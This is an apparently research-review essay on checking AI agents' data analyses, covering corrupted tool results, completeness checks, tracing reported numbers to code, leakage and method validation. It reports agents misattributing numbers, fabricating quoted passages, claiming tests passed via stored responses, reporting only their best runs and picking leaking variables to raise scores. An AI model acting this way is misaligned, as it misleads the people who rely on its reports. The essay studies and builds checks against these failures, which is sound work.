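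In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered what the tool returned but left the source table intact. In one task, the agent had to find the store with the highest revenue, which was Store B with $450,000, but the altered output gave that amount for Store A. Checking whether the amount is reasonable would not expose this error, because the amount is correct. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks, such changes lowered success rates by 26 to 39 percentage points, from between 92% and 99%. Most of the tables had fewer than a dozen rows, so the agents could easily have looked at the original.

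A second attempt helped when the tool returned clean data the second time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, starting from scratch raised success from 89% to 100%, because the researchers had altered only one tool result. They then controlled the data the agent received on 24 further tasks, with two attempts at each task in each condition. Given clean data, all 48 fresh attempts succeeded, as did 47 of 48 attempts to review the earlier work. When every relevant tool result was false, none of the 96 attempts succeeded. Nearly all of the difference in success came from the data rather than the instruction to verify.

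Mazumder and Lia found the same limit with stale data. On timeouts, automatic retries raised their weakest agent, a Llama model, from 3 to 10 successes out of 10. On stale data, it stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 with every remedy they tried, since querying an outdated source again returns the same outdated answer. They wrote the ten scenarios for each fault themselves and present the result as a hypothesis.

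### Hazards already in the files

In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman tested agents whose tools all worked but whose files had problems. They gave the agents raw data from ten collections and scored separately whether the prepared data were right and whether the agent warned the user about known hazards, such as a dropped source, undeclared partial coverage, or unconverted units.

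One file listed the members of the S&P 500 share index, with all the company codes for each date in a single cell. An agent that expected one code per cell failed visibly. Chen and Arifuzzaman point out that it could have read only the first code in each row and returned a normal-looking table that tracked one company instead of the index.

Claude Haiku 4.5 raised 74% of the relevant warnings on its own. The researchers added a planning step before the work and a review step after it. In the planning step, the model set out the goals, the input files and the topics its answer should cover. With both steps it raised 90% of the warnings, compared with 85% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 without them. The researchers credit the planning for most of the improvement in the work itself, and found that retrying after the review added little. Two weaker models did not benefit. The scoring relied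 on keywords, so a warning in the text does not prove that the agent handled the hazard well.

Planning worked, although Kraishan's reminder to check each result had not. The reason is uncertain because the studies used different tasks, but it may be that a plan, unlike a general reminder, gives the agent specific expectations to compare the data with.

Haiku and Sonnet together missed a unit problem in 1 of 38 cases, but they missed a mismatch between the data and their documentation in 36 of 37. Supplying a description of the columns may therefore not be enough.

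### Choosing data in the Earth sciences

Earth scientists often have several datasets that seem to answer the same question, so their field is a good test of whether an agent chooses the right data. Most of the evidence concerns the whole analysis, and only part of it isolates the choice of data. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026) treats the choice as a search problem, using 47,654 pairs of research queries and datasets drawn from a NASA database. It tests how well a system ranks the datasets, but not the analysis that follows.

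*TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) contains 403 tasks that combine weather data, satellite images, maps and simulations. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got only 22.9% of its answers within the permitted error. Nguyen and colleagues blame wrong inputs to the tools, such as the region, period or variable, more than the choice of tool. But Sonnet scored nearly the same on inputs (52 out of 100) as on tool choice (54), so both need checking.

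Mistakes in early stages also carry into later ones. In *OpenEarth-Agent* (2026), GPT-5 scored 76.7% on geospatial analysis when tested on that stage alone, and 58.7% when it had to complete the earlier stages itself.

Newer models make fewer crude errors with data. Zhang and colleagues gave twelve models up to four decades of raw satellite records for 56 sites and asked them 238 questions about changes on the ground. They then looked for the first wrong step in each of 144 failed runs. That step was a data error in 5 of 72 failures among the six leading models, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and in 18 of 72 among the other six.

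Those leading models were still easy to mislead with a faulty instrument. The researchers altered the data from one satellite, usually by scaling its values by up to 20% from 2018 onwards, and left the other satellites' data alone. In 107 (53.5%) of the 200 cases where a model had been right every time on the original data, it gave a wrong answer on the altered data. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 7 of its 21 cases. Removing 5% of the clear images at random changed only 12% of answers, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the drop.

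Comparing the data with another satellite's would have exposed every alteration. Yet only 21% of the wrong runs in these cases mentioned the break in the data, and 3.5% attributed it to the instrument. In one run where data from the satellite Terra had been altered, GPT-6 Sol noted that another satellite, Aqua, "diverges from Terra in recent years", but still reported that the forest had become less green.

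### Checks for completeness

To find missing data, a checker needs a source other than the returned data that shows what should have arrived.

The simplest figure to check is the number of rows. If the planner in the bus lane example knows that the route has 20 journeys a day, then the data for the 20 weekdays before the opening and the 20 after it should have 800 rows. The agent can also have the database count the matching records before downloading them, since counting only the rows in the downloaded file won't show whether any are missing. The agent should count again each time it filters or merges tables, and explain any difference. The eye clinic analysis that lost 184 eyes would have failed this check at its first filter.

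A control total is the sum of an important column, taken from a trusted record such as the accounts. Comparing $32,000 with a ledger total of $48,750 reveals the truncated table. A control total also catches altered amounts, which a row count misses. Neither check catches swapped labels, because the combined revenue of Store A and Store B is the same whichever store gets the $450,000. To catch those, the checker needs a separate total for each store.

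Coverage checks compare the dates and places in the data with those in the request. They need to check at least the first and last dates. In one incident that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe, a program checked only the start date, accepted a series that ended early, and stored it as if it covered the whole period. Counting records per day or month also reveals gaps in the middle. These counts would expose the planner's date error too, because when code reads the month first, the journeys of 1 to 12 February are dated to the second day of each month from January to December, including months that have not happened yet. For maps and climate data, the equivalent check compares the range of latitudes and longitudes with the place in the question.

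A schema describes a table's columns, their types and their meaning. A schema check confirms that the expected columns exist, that each cell holds one value, and that no average includes the codes for missing data, which are sometimes huge numbers such as 10²⁰. Unit labels can also be wrong: Kuznetsov and colleagues found rainfall files whose declared unit did not fit the numbers. Comparing a few values with a known case can catch such errors. If the median bus journey is 1,880, for example, the unit is probably seconds rather than minutes.

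The last check is a second query by another route. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines when an observation can refute a false value. The observation must come from a source at least as authoritative, concern the same thing, refer to the same state or request, rest on information that the fault has not altered, and be sufficient to contradict the value. Repeating the same call often does not provide independent evidence. In the Carnegie Mellon tests, a repeated call returned the same partial data. One of Kuznetsov and colleagues' systems saved downloads without recording which months they covered, and later supplied a summer file when asked for the whole year. Asking again would have returned the same file. For the planner, a monthly summary made from the same export would be no better, but records from the ticket machines could reveal missing journeys.

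The second query also has to come before the agent uses the information. He and colleagues injected faults into simulated retail and airline tasks and found 44 runs in which an agent relied on a false value that other evidence contradicted at some point in the run. In 27 of them, that evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the information.

Whoever sets up the agent can put these checks into code that runs before the analysis and stops it if there is a mismatch. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose that data services also supply a delivery manifest, a machine-readable list of what the agent requested, what it received and what the service left out. They have not yet tested their full set of proposals against ordinary practice, but they cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which restricting models to validated tools raised first-attempt success on seven hydrology tasks from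 about 5% to 82%. Seven tasks is a small sample, but the models received the same descriptions of the data in both conditions. In one run without the tools, the agent's script found the cell areas needed for a weighted average, but the agent left out the weighting.

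## Did each reported number come from the computation?

Even when an agent uses the right data, the numbers in its report can differ from the code's output, because a language model writes the report and nothing forces it to copy the digits that the code printed. In the eye clinic study, the agent nearly always copied its results correctly, but each report covered only one analysis. An agent that runs dozens of experiments has thousands of numbers that it could mix up.

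The provenance of a reported claim is the chain from the sentence back to the number, the output, the code and the data. Someone tracing the planner's claim that "the lane cut journey times by 2.1 minutes" would first look for 2.1 in the run's output, perhaps in the line "difference of means: 2.10". The log should show which script printed that line. The script should load the planner's export and subtract the average journey time after the opening from the average before it. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether the file has changed since the run.

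According to *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), checking whether a reported number came from the computation takes more than an ordinary log of prompts, tool calls and times. The record also needs to show which operation produced each file, which results the agent selected, and what evidence supports each claim.

### How the chain breaks

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. As an integrity check, an AI judge compared each of the 135 submissions with its code and logs, and 114 failed. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the verdicts. In one typical failure, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

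Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 211 reported results from these papers by hand and found that 53 lacked proper support. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. This share of the unsupported results was 81% after adjusting for how the sample was drawn. They conclude that agents misattribute real numbers far more often than they report numbers with no source.

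That figure may count invented numbers as misplaced, because the files contain so many numbers that 88% of deliberately wrong values also matched something in them. For example, one paper's "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only the running time of a step, 1.57 seconds. Other cases are more convincing, such as a score of 0.9992 that was reported for a paper's new method but belonged to the baseline.

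Even a correct value can come with an invented source. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, tested agents that look up specifications in datasheets for electronic components. One model gave the right values but never opened the datasheet, and it made up the passages it quoted. A setting meant to keep answers in the right format had stopped it from making tool calls.

A result may also come from an earlier run. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported a successful test of a live online service, although the test could pass using a stored response without contacting the service.

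Agents can also repeat an experiment and report only the best attempt. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case study by Owen, *InnovationEval*, in which agents did this with near-identical training runs and mentioned it only in passing or not at all. Each reported number comes from a real run, but the best of many noisy results tends to overstate how well the method performs. If accuracy varies around 80% from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 20 runs will average about 81.9%, even though the method hasn't improved.

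An agent can copy digits correctly from a source but report them in the wrong unit or attribute them to the wrong entity. In *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a test on company filings, Claude Opus 5.5 reported an entry of $542 as "$0.54 million". GPT-6 Astra reported that an investment group held 256 shares, but that was the holding of one member firm, and the group held 2,854,645. Such claims passed a check on the digits and arithmetic but failed one on what the number referred to. They made up 68% to 82% of each agent's failing claims.

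Finally, an agent may claim more than the computation's output supports. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments in which agents tried to speed up the training of a language model. Of the results that the agents read as improvements, only 16% beat the run's previous best, but 91% were built on in later experiments.

### Matching a number to its source

The simplest automatic check searches the agent's files for the reported number. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results in the hand-checked set.

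Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares words. It takes the set of words around the number in the paper, C, and the set of words in the label and file path of each matching entry, E. The score is

|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

which is the number of shared words, scaled down so that long, generic labels don't win. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers as decoys. It certifies the reported number only if its score is at least 0.12 and beats every decoy.

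For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, and this match scored 0.38, higher than the decoys. Another paper reported 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number.

Of the 85 results that the checker certified, 78 were traceable when checked by hand. But it certifies only about 23% of results, and most of the others are traceable too, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the traceable results, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among the results not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable. It makes sense to accept the results that both accept and have a person check the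 rest.

Some claims cannot be checked by this kind of matching. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that agents summarise, combine and pass on evidence before they use it, and describes tracing individual claims through long runs as an open problem.

### Catching conflicts during the run

A check at the end comes too late to stop an agent from building on a bad result. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) built RADAR, which checks each operation during the run. RADAR first surveys the files and records which parts it has seen and whether those are all of them. The agent must then request each operation in a fixed form that names the input tables, the operation and the result. RADAR logs the columns and row counts returned, and compares each new request with what it has observed so far. If they conflict, it rejects the request or sends a warning.

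Suppose the agent requests all rows where the country is "United States". If RADAR has a complete list of the values in that column, and the list contains only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the request and returns the list. If it has only a preview, it allows the request, because "United States" may occur further down. In another task, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. A competing agent merged them without a rule for pairing the rows and got a well-formed table of 25 rows instead of five. RADAR rejected the same merge, and its agent then paired the rows by rank.

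Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with six other agents on 1,054 data analysis tasks, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One of the strongest was DS-STAR, in which a language model repeatedly verifies the plan against the code and its results. DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and RADAR made 289, or 28.6% fewer. DS-STAR gave no answer on 84 tasks and RADAR on 24. Without its checks on operations, RADAR made 377 silent errors, and without its initial survey of the files it made 409, so the survey reduced silent errors at least as much as the checks did.

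Most of the improvement came from fewer errors in transforming tables, which fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers. Errors in choosing the data or the subset fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, as expected, since a request for the wrong year can be fully consistent with the files. RADAR still gave a silently wrong answer on 27% of tasks. That figure counts only runs that scored zero, so it excludes partly right answers.

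The checks did not make the runs more expensive. On one benchmark of 104 tasks, RADAR cost $1.16 in total and took 89 seconds per task, while DS-STAR cost $3.47 and took 307 seconds.

### Comparing a paper with its repository

After a run, an auditor can compare the report with the repository of code and results behind it. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a system called ReAgent. It turns each claim in a paper into a structured record of the method, dataset, settings and result, and looks for the code that should implement it. A static check reads this code without running it. A dynamic check then runs the experiments, making only small repairs such as correcting file paths, and compares the results with those in the paper.

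A manual audit of 96 repositories from one automated research system found 28 in which the paper and the code disagreed. The most common problem, in 10 repositories, was code that ran but did something substantially different from the method in the paper. Only one repository contained a hard-coded result. The researchers excluded the other 92 of the original 188 repositories because the report, the code, or necessary data or model files were missing.

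Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but in 8 of these the code contradicted the paper. Someone who only reran the experiments would have approved all 8. ReAgent's static check detected 7 of them.

The counts here are calculated from the accuracy percentages that Shen and colleagues report. ReAgent's static check flagged 23 of the 28 faulty repositories and raised 16 false alarms on the 68 sound ones. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same language model, found 19 and raised 47 false alarms. A third method, adapted from earlier work on auditing AI research, flagged all 28 faulty repositories but also 66 of the 68 sound ones, so its warnings were almost useless for telling the two apart.

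### When the log is too long to read

A full record helps little if nobody has time to read it. The coding sessions that Sun and colleagues collected average about 54,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest has more than 326,000. Long logs are also harder for language models to search. When three models had to find the evidence for a decision that the user later objected to, on average they cited at least one correct piece in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third.

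Sun and colleagues propose evidence-grounded review. A program that uses no language model divides the log into units, each containing a request, the agent's action and the response. It groups the units by task, links related groups, and keeps a pointer from every unit to the original log entry. A language model then reads this organised version instead of the raw log and lists the decisions the user should verify. This improved most scores across eight models. In the longest third of sessions, the 42% rose to about 53%.

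False alarm rates vary widely between models. In a separate test on 100 sessions, half of which contained a decision worth raising, switching from the raw log to the organised one raised the share of these that GLM-5.3 caught from 46% to 54% and lowered its false alarm rate from 36% to 16%. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% but also flagged 84% of the sessions without one, so a user would still have had to read nearly all of them.

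The researchers also added the review to Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, Codex had to choose the best of several classifiers, programs that sort records into categories. A classifier learns from training data, and the developer then scores it on separate validation data to estimate how well it handles records it has never seen. The baseline classified 86 of 120 validation records correctly. A version trained with 80 extra samples got 90 right. Without the review, Codex recommended this version as an improvement of 3.33 percentage points. With the review, Codex traced the extra samples to their origin and found that 8 were slightly altered copies of validation records. It told the user and kept the baseline.

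The code did output the score of 90 out of 120, so a search for the number would not have revealed the problem, which was in the data. The eight leaked records could also explain the gain of four records. Codex ran each task only once with the review and once without, so the five cases illustrate the method but do not measure how often it helps.

Auditing takes far less time than the work it audits. The agents in *Into the Unknown* spent 1,943 hours on their papers, and the evaluation took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per paper. But the verdicts depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. Their own checker needs no language model, but it failed to process 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because the files were too large.

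The simplest checks cover only which tools the agent used. Ye and Lin flag a run if the agent never looked inside the document, or if it never used the text search or the table reader. These rules raised no false alarms on 207 sound runs. They caught all 50 planted faults, but that was guaranteed because each fault omitted the tools the rules check for. The rules would pass an agent that opened the right table but misread it.

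These methods can reduce a log of several hundred pages to a few entries, but a person still has to read those entries.

### Tests that need no known answer

Tracing shows where a number came from but not whether the code was right. Three kinds of test can find errors in the code even when nobody knows the true answer.

Recomputation means repeating the calculation separately. Using a spreadsheet, the planner finds that the 400 journeys before the opening took 12,560 minutes in total, an average of 31.4, and the 400 after it took 11,720 minutes, an average of 29.3. The difference is 2.1 minutes, as reported. If the agent had compared medians instead, its figures would probably not match the planner's. But if the planner starts from a table that the agent has already split into "before" and "after", recomputing won't reveal any journeys that the agent put in the wrong group. The monitor that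 recomputed totals from truncated tables had the same weakness.

An invariant is a property that must hold whatever the answer turns out to be. Totals are often invariant. If 10 mm of rain falls on 100 km² and 40 mm on a neighbouring 50 km², the volumes are 1 million and 2 million cubic metres, which average 20 mm over the combined 150 km². Code that ignores the areas gives 25 mm, which implies 3.75 million cubic metres, more than fell. Physical limits can be checked in the same way. A bus that covers a 12 km route in 4 minutes would be travelling at 180 km/h. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend running such checks automatically after each operation, and also checking that the number of missing values has not grown. These checks would miss the planner's date error, because 300 journeys before and 500 after still add up to 800, and every journey time is still possible.

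A metamorphic test changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. The planner adds 5 minutes to every journey from 1 March onwards in the original file and reruns the script. The saving should fall from 2.1 minutes to −2.9. If the script prints 2.1 again, the number is probably hard-coded or comes from a saved result. If the code has put 100 February journeys in the "after" group, only 400 of the group's 500 journeys are 5 minutes longer, so its average rises by 4 minutes instead of 5, which exposes the date error. But the test would not show that the script compares medians instead of means, because adding 5 minutes to every journey also raises the median by 5.

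A failed metamorphic test does not always mean an error. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 such tests of language models, based on rules such as "a paraphrased question should get the same answer". The researchers inspected 937 failures, and only about 62% were real errors. The planner's rule is exact arithmetic, so false alarms should be rarer if the same script runs both times. If the agent runs again, it might write different code, and that alone could change the result.

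### What a complete chain proves

A complete chain proves how the agent produced a number. Rerunning the analysis adds less than it seems to because a faithful rerun reproduces the original bugs, as Kuznetsov and colleagues warn. Tests can find some of those bugs, but the agent may still have written correct code for the wrong question.

Suppose the planner has traced the 2.1 minutes back to an unaltered export, and the script has passed all three kinds of test. If the council also retimed the traffic lights along the route on 1 March, the planner still can't tell from the log, the code or the table how much of the saving came from the bus lane.

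## Does the method answer the question?

The planner asked how much time the bus lane saved. The agent's 2.1 minutes is the difference between the average journey before 1 March (31.4 minutes) and the average after it (29.3). The time saved is the difference between 29.3 and what the same journeys would have averaged without the lane, which nobody observed. Statisticians call the quantity that a question is about the estimand. Writing it down is the first step in validating a method, because an agent can correctly calculate the wrong quantity.

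Write F for the average in February, M₁ for the average in March with the lane, and M₀ for the unobserved average in March without it. Then

M₁ − F = (M₁ − M₀) + (M₀ − F).

The agent computed the left-hand side. The estimand is M₁ − M₀, and M₀ − F is the effect of everything else that changed, such as the retimed traffic lights. If M₀ was 30.1 minutes, the lane saved 0.8 minutes and the other changes saved 1.3. Collecting data on more journeys would narrow the confidence interval around 2.1 but would not separate the two parts. A comparison with a similar route would not remove the effect of the lights either, because the council retimed them only on this route.

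The planner's request also leaves open whether to average over journeys or passengers. Suppose 100 of the 400 journeys run in the rush hour, carry 60 passengers each and became 6 minutes faster, while the other 300 carry 20 passengers each and became 0.8 minutes faster. The average journey became 2.1 minutes faster, but the average passenger's journey became 3.4 minutes faster. Both figures are correct, but a council that cares about passengers needs the second.

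### A correct answer to a different question

Companies have the same difficulty with promotions. A discount can look successful because many customers use it, yet lose money if most of them would have ordered anyway. The company's database records how many people used the discount, but not how many orders it caused.

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 business tasks at a simulated food delivery company with 81 million orders. Because the researchers built the simulation, they know facts that a real company might never learn, such as which couriers stole orders. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored at least 95 out of 100 on only 34.8% of the tasks. The models often analysed the wrong quantity or optimised the wrong objective. In laboratory science, *SciWorkBench* (2026) describes agents that recognise the relevant theory, then follow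 a plausible but incorrect workflow because they have not matched the method to the structure of the data.

Survey data make this mistake especially easy. Suppose a region has 90,000 city households and 10,000 rural ones, and a survey interviews 500 of each so that it has enough rural answers. Each city household in the survey then represents 180 households and each rural one represents 20. These numbers are the survey weights. If 200 of the city households and 25 of the rural ones have no car, the plain share is 225 out of 1,000, or 22.5%. The weighted share is

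(200 × 180 + 25 × 20) / 100,000 = 36.5%.

An agent that averages the column gets the correct average for the sample, but not for the region. The survey's design also affects the margin of error. If interviewers visit whole streets, 1,000 households provide less information than 1,000 chosen independently, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. The ordinary formula then gives an interval that is too narrow.

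*Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026) reports tests by the research company Mathematica of models on 35 tasks using individual records from the American Community Survey. When the models could run code, they got between 75% and 92% of the descriptive tasks right, depending on the model. Scores varied more on causal tasks. ChatGPT 5.1 got all of those right but made mistakes on population estimates. Badly labelled variables and weak documentation lowered performance across models. Nigenda and colleagues do not break the errors down by cause, so the share caused by mishandled survey weights is unknown.

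### Leakage

When an agent builds a predictive model, the estimand is usually how well the model will do on new cases. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, defines data leakage as developing a model with information that is unavailable for the target prediction. Leakage makes the measured accuracy a poor estimate of how well the model will do on new cases.

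For example, a hospital wants to predict on admission which patients will stay longer than a week. It tests two models on 1,000 past patients, 300 of whom stayed longer than a week. Model A uses age and the diagnosis on arrival, and predicts correctly for 780 of the 1,000 patients. Model B predicts a long stay if the record shows more than ten blood tests, and is correct for 920, because patients who stay longer have more tests.

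| | Accuracy on past records | Accuracy at admission |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78% | 78% |
| Model B | 92% | 70% |

A patient who has just arrived has had no blood tests, so Model B predicts a short stay for everyone. If 300 in every 1,000 new patients stay long, it is right about the other 700. An agent that picks the model with the higher score picks the worse one. Holding back some patients to evaluate the models doesn't help, because their records also contain the later blood tests.

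*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on simulated hospital records, where the task was to predict death from what is known at admission. Scores could range from 0 to 1, and guessing would score about 0.08, the share of patients who die. A baseline model that used information from after admission scored 0.45, but only 0.27 when refitted without that information. A simple model that never used it scored 0.33.

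When the score was their only goal, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose a leaking variable in 10 out of 10 runs. When the instructions limited them to information available at admission, neither did so in 10 runs. A single chat run with Claude Fable 5.1 didn't leak with or without this instruction. The instruction had been less reliable with older models: GPT-4o still leaked in 4 of 10 runs and an earlier DeepSeek model in 9 of 10. A program with no language model, which adds whichever variable raises the score most, also leaked, so the goal causes the leaking as much as the agent does.

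Other leaks arise from how an analyst splits the data. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents predicted share returns over 20 days. Some tested their models on randomly chosen periods, but neighbouring periods overlap, so the training data contained part of the test answers. In 26 of 28 such runs, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one it achieved. When the instructions required a gap between training and test periods, no claim was more than 0.049 too high. Several agents running on Claude Opus and Fable noticed the leak by themselves and chose a better split.

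These mistakes are much older than agents. According to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan catalogued 294 papers with leakage in 17 fields. One common form of leakage occurs when an analyst creates artificial examples of a rare outcome by blending real ones before splitting the data. Some training records are then nearly copies of test records. Even steps that ignore the outcome, such as rescaling columns or merging rare categories, can bias the score if they come before the split. Moscovich and Rosset showed that this bias can go in either direction, according to *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026). *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports leakage in two open-source systems that conduct research automatically.

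One of several ways to find leaks without new data is to check how well each column predicts the outcome by itself. A suspiciously good column, such as the blood test count, needs an explanation. In *AdaPRA* (2026), a separate checking agent runs this check with read-only access to the files, and has to support its findings about the model with numbers it has computed.

Another check is to shuffle the outcomes among the patients and repeat the whole analysis. Accuracy should fall to the level of chance. If it doesn't, the analyst has probably used the test patients' outcomes somewhere, for instance to pick the 10 most promising genes out of 10,000 before splitting the data. But shuffling would not reveal the flaw in Model B, because it also breaks the link between blood tests and length of stay.

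Catching leaks of that kind requires knowing when each value became available. Bao and colleagues label every column with the time it became available, treat a derived column as available only if all its sources are, and reject any column without a documented source. These checks caught variables that the researchers had renamed, which a filter on column names missed. Independent clinicians have not yet confirmed the labels.

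### New data and outside evidence

A useful test of a method needs evidence that did not shape the analysis, but agents' tests of their own methods are often circular. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 runs by eight models on 100 research tasks and found circular validation in 69.0% of the runs and a mismatch between method and conclusion in 77.5%.

Data from a later period are a good source because nobody could have used them. In one *Argo-Bench* task, the agent gets the company's records through April and forecasts a cost for May that depends on the city's minimum pay rule for couriers. Repeating April's figure of $1.44 million gives a forecast that is off by $1.41 million. The reference solution derives the rule from six of the 235 tables and scores 94 out of 100.

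Success on later data shows that a method predicts well under similar conditions, but conditions may change. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) measures how much performance remains in a different group of patients by dividing the score there by the score without the change, so a fall from 0.75 to 0.60 gives 0.8. An unusual test period can also make a good method look bad. In the financial study, 96% of valid runs had a negative score on the practice data, yet 98% had positive scores in all four real rounds. Good predictions also don't establish a cause. For example, April's buses will probably take about 29.3 minutes whether the lane or the lights made them faster.

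For a causal question, the best outside evidence is usually an experiment. In the 1970s, a US job training programme admitted applicants at random. Comparing those it admitted with those it turned away gave an estimated gain of $1,794 in yearly earnings. Economists have since used the data, known as the LaLonde data, to test methods for estimating effects without random admission. They replace the applicants who were turned away with people from general surveys and check whether a method still produces an estimate of $1,794.

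A language model may remember that number. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) therefore disguised the data and added a known amount to the true effect. The agent's estimates rose by about $800 for every $1,000 added and were almost never near $1,794, so the agent was using the data. However, even with the full set of instructions and tools, its typical error was 19% with one survey as the comparison group and 52% with the other.

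Agreement with an outside figure can be misleading if the figure is wrong. Tomitsuka and colleagues cite an audit by Jin and colleagues that found errors in 62.8% of the reference answers in one widely used database benchmark and 52.8% in another, mostly because the people who wrote the answers had misread the data.

### Planted effects and negative controls

Adding a known amount to the LaLonde data is an example of a planted effect. The checker puts a known answer into artificial or altered data and sees whether the analysis finds it. If it does, the method can detect such an effect, something that can seldom be tested with real data alone.

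A correct answer doesn't establish that the agent found the effect for good reasons. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) is an artificial collection of patient records with planted causes of disease. Three of the runs found exactly the right set of causes, but their reasoning differed widely, and some correct answers had no analysis supporting them. Claude Haiku 4.5 paid for simulated experiments in 18 of its 40 eligible runs, but its code used a result in only 11 of those 18.

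Artificial data are also tidier than real data. The company in *Argo-Bench* has no outdated tables or contradictory figures. Three consultants who advised on the design called this the largest difference from their customers' systems. A method that works on such data may still fail on real data.

A negative control is a comparison where the effect should be absent. Suppose the lane covers only 4 km of the planner's 12 km route. If buses also saved 0.9 minutes on the other 8 km, something other than the lane probably caused that saving, which leaves at most 1.2 of the 2.1 minutes for the lane. The lights along the 4 km may account for part of the 1.2 too. The control can mislead in two ways. A lane could speed up the rest of the route by keeping buses evenly spaced, and the control would miss a cause that acts only where the lane is.

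Shuffling the data is a negative control that can reveal when an agent is relying on what it already knows. If the agent still names the same genes after the measurements are shuffled, it is not using the measurements. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), agents analysing single-cell measurements could be highly accurate even when their answers barely responded to changes in the evidence. Tests with disguised gene names showed that the agents' prior knowledge could compete with the data. The researchers point out that an average drop in performance on shuffled data doesn't show whether any particular answer followed the evidence.

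### Assumption diagnostics and sensitivity analysis

Statistical methods make assumptions about the data, and diagnostics test some of them. The eye clinic agent ran no diagnostics until the researchers asked. Diagnostics are only useful if the agent acts on the results, so *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) scores the agent's decision to continue or stop at each stage of an analysis. An agent gets credit for stopping early with good reason and loses credit for a calculation that the evidence doesn't justify, even if the final report doesn't rely on it.

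A clean diagnostic means that the data don't visibly contradict the assumption. A violation may not show up in a small dataset, and some assumptions can't be tested with the data at hand. For example, no calculation on the planner's table can show that nothing else happened on 1 March.

Sensitivity analysis changes an assumption and measures how far the answer moves. It would have exposed the problem with the supernova result from the astrophysics tests, in which the data could not determine the universe's expansion rate. Rawat and Flek explain that the agent allowed any rate from 50 to 90 km/s/Mpc and that its estimate only reflected this range. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 70 and the standard deviation is 40/√12 ≈ 11.5. The answer looks sensible because astronomers' own measurements are close to 70. Allowing 60 to 100 instead would move the estimate to 80,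 which shows that it came from the assumed range.

Comparing the results with published ones would have helped less here. The same runs also put the share of dark energy in the universe at 0.722, close to the published value of 0.720, so a reader might have trusted the whole report. Rawat and Flek write that the agent estimated the expansion rate without authorisation, although they request that estimate in the prompt in their appendix.

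The planner can ask how much time the retimed lights would have to save to explain the whole time saving. If similar retiming elsewhere never saved more than a minute, and nothing else changed, the lane saved at least 1.1 minutes. But a sensitivity analysis covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to vary. When several choices are defensible, they may give different answers without any of them being wrong.

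### A search for a new particle

Particle physicists combine most of these methods because they cannot observe a new particle directly and instead look for more collisions of a certain kind than known physics predicts. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) reviews the practice and argues that agents should follow it too. A made-up search shows how the steps fit together.

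An agent first designs a filter that selects promising collisions, using only simulated data. The real data in the range of interest stay hidden until the filter is final, a practice physicists call blinding. Otherwise the agent could adjust the filter, even unintentionally, until a random bump in the data looked like a particle.

The physicists next test the analysis with planted effects. They mix 500 simulated decays of the new particle into simulated collisions from known processes. If the analysis recovers about 500, it works on simulated data, but if it recovers 350, it loses part of the signal. It should find about zero when no decays are added.

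The simulation may be wrong, so the physicists compare it with real collisions in a control region, a nearby range where they expect no new particle. The simulation predicts 50,000 collisions there, and the detector recorded 51,000, which is 2% more. The physicists therefore raise the simulation's prediction for the hidden range by 2%, from 10,000 collisions to 10,200.

Then they open the hidden data and count 10,300. Such counts vary by about the square root of the expected number, here 101, so an excess of 100 is unremarkable. Without the control region, they would have seen an excess of 300 over a prediction of 10,000, or three standard deviations. Known processes alone produce an excess that large about once in 740 searches.

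Even that would be weaker evidence than it looks if the agent had searched 50 separate ranges. The chance of at least one such excess would be

1 − (1 − 0.00135)⁵⁰ ≈ 6.5%.

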